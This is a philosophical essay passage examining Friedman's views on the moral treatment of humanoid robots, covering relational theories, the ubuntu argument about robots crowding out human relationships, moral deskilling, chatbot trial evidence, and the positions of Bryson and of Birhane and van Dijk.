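Müller is closer to Friedman than *Artefacts of Change* suggests. Friedman lists him there among the sceptics who see no ethical reason to give robots moral treatment. But Müller thinks we should take seriously people's empathy for things without moral status, and he suggests this empathy produces a "derived moral status". The two would probably still disagree about the man who beats his own robot in a locked garage. Friedman would still worry about the man, but if nobody feels anything for the robot, it is hard to see where a derived status would come from.

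Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the relational turn puts human values and perspectives at its centre. If people's responses confer moral status, then human beings decide who gets it. This objection is awkward for Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, who count avoiding human-centred bias among the strengths of their approach. It is less awkward for Friedman, who argues openly for the sake of human beings.

Sætra also argues that the relational turn is a property-based theory in disguise, because how we relate to a being depends on its properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim the reverse, that the property-based approach is relationalism in disguise. Sætra seems right that properties help cause relationships. Sony gave the AIBO its tail before any owner met it, and owners would probably have grown less attached to a plain box. But what causes a relationship need not justify the duties within it. Two people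 may become friends because they both keep terriers, but what they later owe each other does not depend on the terriers. Sætra's objection therefore does not refute the relational turn by itself. Nor does it count against Friedman's view, since she already says that a robot's humanlike features produce people's responses.

Adrienne de Ruiter raises a harder problem in *Dangerous liaisons* (2025). Some philosophers also explain human moral status relationally, as something that comes from the practices through which people learn to respect and value each other. But companies design social AI to evoke moral responses, so those responses are not enough to establish moral status, and a relational theory needs further normative grounds.

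Friedman's view faces a version of this problem. Her reasons for treating robots well depend on human responses that manufacturers produce on purpose, even though she does not derive moral status from those responses. A company could, for example, build a robot that weeps whenever a customer tries to cancel the subscription. If ignoring humanlike distress makes people callous, the customer would seem to have a moral reason to keep paying.

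Friedman could reply that the company is at fault and that the law should forbid such designs. This would fit her call for caution about humanoids, but it would not help the customer who has to decide tonight. A better reply might use her preference for negative rights. A customer who cancels and walks away from a weeping robot leaves it alone, which is all a right against interference requires. Switching it off while it begs would be a harder case, and she would need to explain how refusing a machine's demands differs from cruelty to it.

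*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* lists five objections to the social-relational approach: it makes moral status depend on human recognition, neglects intrinsic properties, favours human beings, leaves out AI with no social life, and could lead to exploitation. Most of these apply only to theories of moral status, and Friedman does not offer one. The objection about nonsocial AI is still somewhat relevant to her argument. If a faceless program in a data centre could suffer, her argument would do little to protect it, because ignoring it would hardly feel like ignoring a person. She could accept this, since she writes about today's humanoid robots, but she would need a theory of moral status as soon as any machine could feel.

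The chapter's emphasis on intelligence and self-awareness raises a separate difficulty. Friedman argues that current robots are not moral patients because they cannot feel. But if some other property were sufficient, robots that cannot feel could still be moral patients. Her claim therefore depends on choosing feeling as the criterion, and *Artefacts of Change* does not defend that choice against rival properties.

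Arguments that we should treat animals and robots well in order to become better people also face an objection from the relational side. Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that they base the reason entirely on the person who acts, whereas we expect a moral reason to concern at least partly the one who receives the treatment. He also wondered how widely such arguments would protect animals and robots, since being kind to a single pet animal or pet robot might be enough to make someone compassionate. He granted, though, that many animals would fare well if everyone did that.

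Friedman's premises allow a reply to each point, though neither reply is her own. It does seem wrong for the reason to leave out a victim who can suffer, but if an AIBO feels nothing, there may be no victim to include. On the single pet robot, her argument is mainly about the damage cruelty does, and kindness to one robot would not obviously undo the effect of beating another.

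## Why relations with people come first: ubuntu, Bryson and Birhane

Friedman thinks a person can treat a robot kindly for years and still lose something morally important. Her example is Chuck, a Texan who appears in the 2019 documentary *Hi AI!* with Harmony, a humanoid sex robot. They share morning coffee, talk by a campfire and take a road trip, much as a new couple might. Chuck does nothing cruel, but in her ubuntu paper Friedman worries that he has given a robot the place a human partner might have had.

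Friedman uses the term "crowding out" for individual cases in which someone spends so much time with a humanoid robot that they see much less of other people. She does not mean a world overrun with robots, which she considers a remote possibility.

### The argument from ubuntu

The Zulu saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, roughly "I am because we are", expresses the ubuntu idea that people become fully human through other people. The traits that make someone human in this moral sense include compassion, generosity and hospitality, so Chuck could become more or less human depending on how he lives with others.

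Friedman states two premises and a conclusion, which she then applies to crowding out. Spelled out, the steps are:

1. People become fully human through humane relations with other human beings.
2. Humane relations involve human equality, reciprocity and solidarity.
3. Relations with present humanoid robots involve none of these.
4. So nobody can become fully human through relations with such robots alone.
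5. People have limited time for social relations, so time they spend on robots may leave less for people.
6. People have a moral obligation to become more fully human, so it is morally concerning if robots crowd out human relations.

The three characteristics in step 2 come from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke. Friedman argues that Chuck and Harmony are not equals because Harmony is not human, lacks human capacities and has a lower moral standing. People can also buy and sell it. The relationship is not reciprocal because Harmony can only imitate caring for Chuck, even though he may care for it. Solidarity requires people to invest affection and emotion in each other, and only Chuck can do so.

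The point about equality is ambiguous. If human equality requires both partners to belong to the human species, every robot fails by definition, even one that can care. If it requires similar capacities or moral standing, a future robot might qualify. Friedman appeals to all of these, but she limits her conclusion to current robots, which suggests that she does not want it to be true merely by definition.

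Steps 1 to 4 would also apply to a dog, since a dog is not human either, but few people would conclude that there is something wrong with keeping a dog. The moral concern arises only when the dog or the robot takes the place of people, so the argument depends heavily on step 5.

Friedman takes ubuntu as given and also chooses which parts of it to use. She concentrates on equality, reciprocity and solidarity, partly because they are easy to apply to robots. There is no complete list of the relevant traits, and someone who put gentleness first might find the case less clear, since Chuck can at least practise being gentle with Harmony. Friedman could answer that ubuntu requires people to show such traits towards other human beings.

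### Robots that bring people together

Some robots seem to help people form relations with other people. Designers made the robot Kaspar to help autistic children become more open to social contact. Friedman also mentions research in which social robots prompted conversations between residents of a community for older adults. If ubuntu values human relations highly, it might give people a reason to welcome such robots.

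Friedman replies that a child does not become more fully human through the relation with Kaspar itself. Kaspar may help the child develop social skills, but the child then has to use them with people. The benefit disappears if the child prefers to stay with the robot. Friedman cites work by Nyholm and Lily Frank reporting that Kaspar's developers worry about this.

Her reply is convincing, but it makes the conclusion less general. Whether a robot is a problem depends on what its user does after switching it off, so the same model could help one child and isolate another.

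Coeckelbergh (2022), in *The Ubuntu Robot*, also thinks that how a robot is used matters more than how it is built. He argues that Western companion robots reflect an individualistic culture, in which designers build a robot to serve one lonely person at home. In an ubuntu community, a robot with the same hardware would have a role in the group and take its goals from the group. He doubts that people who expect to find company in their community would accept a robot designed to relieve loneliness. This suggests that crowding out is sometimes a result of isolation as well as a cause of it, since Chuck may have turned to Harmony because he was already isolated.

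### Which claims about machines still hold

Friedman, writing about the robots of 2022, followed philosophers who deny that robots are rational or can think as humans do, partly because robots lack self-consciousness. By 2026, AI systems can prove difficult theorems and work for hours without supervision, so it is hard to deny that they reason in a practical sense. One can still define rationality to require self-consciousness, but then the dispute is about consciousness rather than ability.

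Friedman's argument does not need the claim about reasoning, because reciprocity and solidarity depend mainly on feeling, and better reasoning is not evidence that a machine feels anything. It is still reasonable to doubt that Harmony cares about Chuck, but Friedman is too confident when she says that robots cannot feel emotions, given how little we understand consciousness. People also still own robots and do not treat them as moral equals.

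Friedman also asks how something that isn't human could understand what it means to be human. This question is harder to answer now that chatbots can discuss grief or jealousy at length. But a robot could understand Chuck's grief without caring about it. Recent progress may therefore leave step 3 mostly intact while making step 5 more pressing, because people are more likely to spend their evenings with a robot that talks well.

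### How ubuntu can support the moral standing of robots

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, also start from ubuntu, but they conclude that a robot could be a person, meaning a being with high moral standing. Their examples come from two novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, the robot Klara is a loyal companion to a sick girl, Josie, and becomes part of her family's life. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, the robot Adam is sentient and highly intelligent. It reports its owner's girlfriend for lying in court and gives away the couple's money, and the owner smashes it with a hammer.

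Jecker and colleagues count Klara as a person but not Adam. They judge personhood by whether a being can take part in a human community and shows virtues such as kindness and loyalty, and they do not require sentience. They note that some African traditions recognise duties to ancestors, who are not sentient, for as long as the ancestors remain connected to the community. They still think the owner was wrong to destroy Adam so violently, because a robot with a place in human relations deserves some respect even if it is not a person.

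Friedman asks whether Chuck can become fully human through Harmony, while Jecker and colleagues ask whether a robot like Harmony could itself be a person. They disagree mainly over whether care has to involve feeling. Friedman says that a robot without feelings cannot reciprocate care. Jecker and colleagues draw on work by Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley, who hold that a carer's expressive behaviour matters more than the carer's inner states.

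Suppose engineers made Harmony as considerate as Klara, but it still felt nothing. Jecker and colleagues could regard it as a person once it had a place in a community, but Friedman would still say it did not return Chuck's care. If the engineers instead gave Harmony real feelings and made it as indifferent as Adam to the people around it, Friedman's point about reciprocity would be weaker, but Jecker and colleagues would deny that Harmony was a person.

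Ubuntu can recognise moral ties to beings that do not feel, as it does with ancestors. But ancestors were once human members of the community, so their example gives limited support for ties to a machine that has never felt anything. Friedman's requirement also fits interdependence better, because Chuck cannot do much for a partner that has no wellbeing.

In practice, the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Jecker and colleagues would save a human before a robot if other things were equal, and they say that today's robots are not like Klara. They also accept that social robots can harm human relations, and partly blame companies that design robots for profit. But they are more hopeful than Friedman that better design could make robots good members of a community.

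### Moral deskilling

In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman adds an argument for worrying about Chuck that does not depend on ubuntu. It uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling". Vallor compares moral skills to practical ones such as shoemaking. People acquire both by repeated practice, so they may lose a skill, or never develop it, if technology takes the practice away.

Friedman's example is patience. People learn it by putting up with each other's faults, such as a partner's habit of being late. A robot programmed to meet its owner's every need gives them little to put up with. The sex robot Roxxxy has different "personality" settings, and an owner used to changing these might find it harder to accept a human partner who is moody or wants to talk about something else.

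Deskilling can happen without crowding out. Chuck could see his friends as often as before but be less patient with them. He also doesn't have to mistreat Harmony, since the danger comes from how little the robot requires of him. Unlike an argument about cruelty, this one therefore also applies to users who are kind to their robots.

One weakness is that most people get plenty of practice at being patient with people such as colleagues and relatives. A robot at home would probably have to replace much of its owner's human contact before the owner lost the skill. Designers could also make robots less obliging, although customers might not buy them.

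Many people may also find a perfectly obliging partner unsatisfying. Friedman cites Dylan Evans, who argues that people want a partner who is free to leave but chooses to stay. If he is right, many owners would tire of their robots. But some people do find artificial partners attractive. Friedman mentions Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who married his holographic girlfriend in 2018. His case shows that such attachments are possible, but not how common they are or how they affect a person's patience.

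### Evidence on crowding out

The best experiments on whether artificial companions reduce human contact concern chatbots, which, unlike humanoid robots, have no body. If Friedman is right that a humanlike body strengthens people's attachment, robots might have larger effects. But chatbots are cheap and people can use them on their phones, so they may spend more time with them than with robots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They found no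 significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and socialise less. This would be expected if chatbots crowded out human contact, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots because they already have less company. The trial can't separate these explanations because it randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, while participants largely decided how much to use it. It also had no control group without ChatGPT, so it could not show whether using a chatbot at all reduces human contact. The researchers acknowledged the lack of a control group, according to the news summary *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*.

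Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied companion chatbots more directly in a smaller trial of 183 people, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Using a chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. Participants who anthropomorphised the chatbot more did report greater effects on their relationships with family and friends, which fits Friedman's view that seeing a machine as human makes it matter more socially. But these effects could be good or bad, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to anthropomorphise.

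Neither trial supports the claim that artificial companions generally take the place of people, at least within a month. The trials are weaker evidence about someone who lives with a robot for ten years. A small effect could also be concentrated in a few heavy users, the isolated cases Friedman has in mind.

Friedman also cites Sangseok You and Lionel Robert, who found that workers could become attached to robots in a way that split teams into competing subgroups. Their study is closer to her topic because the robots had bodies. It also suggests that robots could damage human relations in another way, by making colleagues less cooperative even if they spend as much time together as before.

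### Bryson's case for robots as servants

Friedman takes the premise about limited time from Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that people should treat robots as servants and never as peers, because people design, make and own robots and determine their goals. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own". In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explained that she had assumed everyone agreed that humans cannot be slaves, so she expected the earlier title to emphasise that robots are not human.

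Bryson bases the point about time on the work of the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. People have limited time and attention for social relationships, and she thinks they increasingly spend it on substitutes such as television and computer games. A robot companion would be a more convincing substitute. Its owner could delete an embarrassing event from its memory or switch it off to go to bed early, which would make it less risky company than a friend.

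Bryson judges such a companion partly by what its owner would otherwise have done. If Chuck would have spent the evening with friends, Harmony has replaced time with them, but if he would have watched television alone, it has replaced only the television. She accepts that a robot may benefit some isolated people. Friedman's step 5 is therefore plausible as a claim about what can happen, but it doesn't follow from a limit on social time that time with robots usually replaces time with people.

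Bryson also argues that robot builders have a duty to make robots to which owners owe nothing. A robot should not suffer, and its memories should be backed up so that the owner can replace the body. Nobody would then hesitate over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. She adds that robots should not look human if that can be avoided.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that societies construct both their ethical systems and their machines, so they have to decide what place AI should have rather than discover it. She concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". This would rule out deliberately building a robot that can suffer, even if engineers knew how.

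### Whether finite time fits with negative rights

Friedman relies on Bryson's premise in the ubuntu paper, but elsewhere she defends negative rights for humanoid robots. Bryson would probably see little need for such rights, since she compares abusing a robot to damaging a car or a piano. Friedman can consistently accept Bryson's premise and reject this comparison. Whether Chuck may beat Harmony does not depend on how much time he has for friends, and refraining from beating it takes no time.

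Giving robots rights, however, might change how people see them. Bryson wants the public to understand that robots are just machines, so that people do not spend too much time and money on them. If the law gave Harmony a right to freedom from violence, Chuck might feel more justified in treating it as a partner. A law meant to protect human character could then contribute to crowding out relations with people.

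Friedman does not address this problem in the ubuntu paper. One possible reply, which is not hers, is that lawmakers could make clear that the rights exist for people's sake. Laws against damaging graves, for example, do not lead people to treat gravestones as companions. But humanoid robots, unlike gravestones, can talk and already encourage people to see them as someone. Whether legal protection would strengthen that impression is an empirical question.

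The two positions fit together best if people also follow Bryson's advice to avoid humanlike designs where possible. Fewer people would then be tempted to replace a partner with a robot, and the rights would be less necessary.

### Birhane and van Dijk's objection to the whole debate

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agree with Bryson that human welfare should come first, but they reject the word "slave" because they think it implies that robots can be dehumanised. They think debating whether robots qualify for rights makes a similar mistake, because robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

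Birhane and van Dijk start from the idea that being human means experiencing the world through a living body and through practices shared with other people. Technology becomes part of this experience, as a cane does for a blind person, but has no experience of its own. In their view, a robot is a more complicated cane. The comparison will not settle the question for someone who thinks engineers could one day build a machine with experiences, but Birhane and van Dijk doubt that anyone ever will.

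Birhane and van Dijk nevertheless accept something close to Friedman's argument about mistreatment. They discuss Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. The actor suffered no injustice, but some participants were deeply distressed by what they thought they had done. Birhane and van Dijk compare a robot to the actor. If people treat robots as slaves, the only possible victims are the people who make themselves slave owners and perhaps society at large.

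Friedman lists Birhane and van Dijk among the sceptics about treating robots morally, but on this point they largely agree with her. The comparison with Milgram is limited for both sides, because his participants thought the victim was real, whereas Chuck knows Harmony is a robot. Birhane and van Dijk also draw a different conclusion from Friedman's. They think society may have reason to reject such practices, but they do not think this gives robots rights.

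They also object that the debate distracts from harm that machines already do to people. They mention Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who said in 2019 that a delivery robot had blocked her way onto the pavement and trapped her on the road. Asking whether the robot has a right to use the pavement is, they write, "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They think Sophia gets too much attention compared with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can collect data about people's homes.

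In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) extend the case to law. They warn that robot rights could shield harmful AI from legal accountability, and they put this somewhat more strongly in the abstract. In a 2021 version for the We Robot conference, they wrote that the best comparison for robot rights is corporate rights, and that AI ethics should focus on limits on machines.

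Friedman's negative rights face a serious difficulty because owners and manufacturers could use them against people. A robot cannot go to court by itself, so its owner or manufacturer would probably do so on its behalf. For example, a company could invoke a security robot's right to freedom from violence against someone who disabled it because it kept following them. Friedman's reasons would allow an exception here, because rights that exist to protect people should not apply where they harm people, though she does not make this argument herself. With enough such exceptions, however, the rights would amount to little more than a ban on cruelty.

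The charge of distraction applies less to the ubuntu paper, which is about what robots may do to human beings. But Birhane and van Dijk are most concerned about people already harmed by technology, such as those who face biased algorithms or are badly paid to label data. Someone who shares their priorities could accept the whole ubuntu argument and still think these people need help more urgently than Chuck does.
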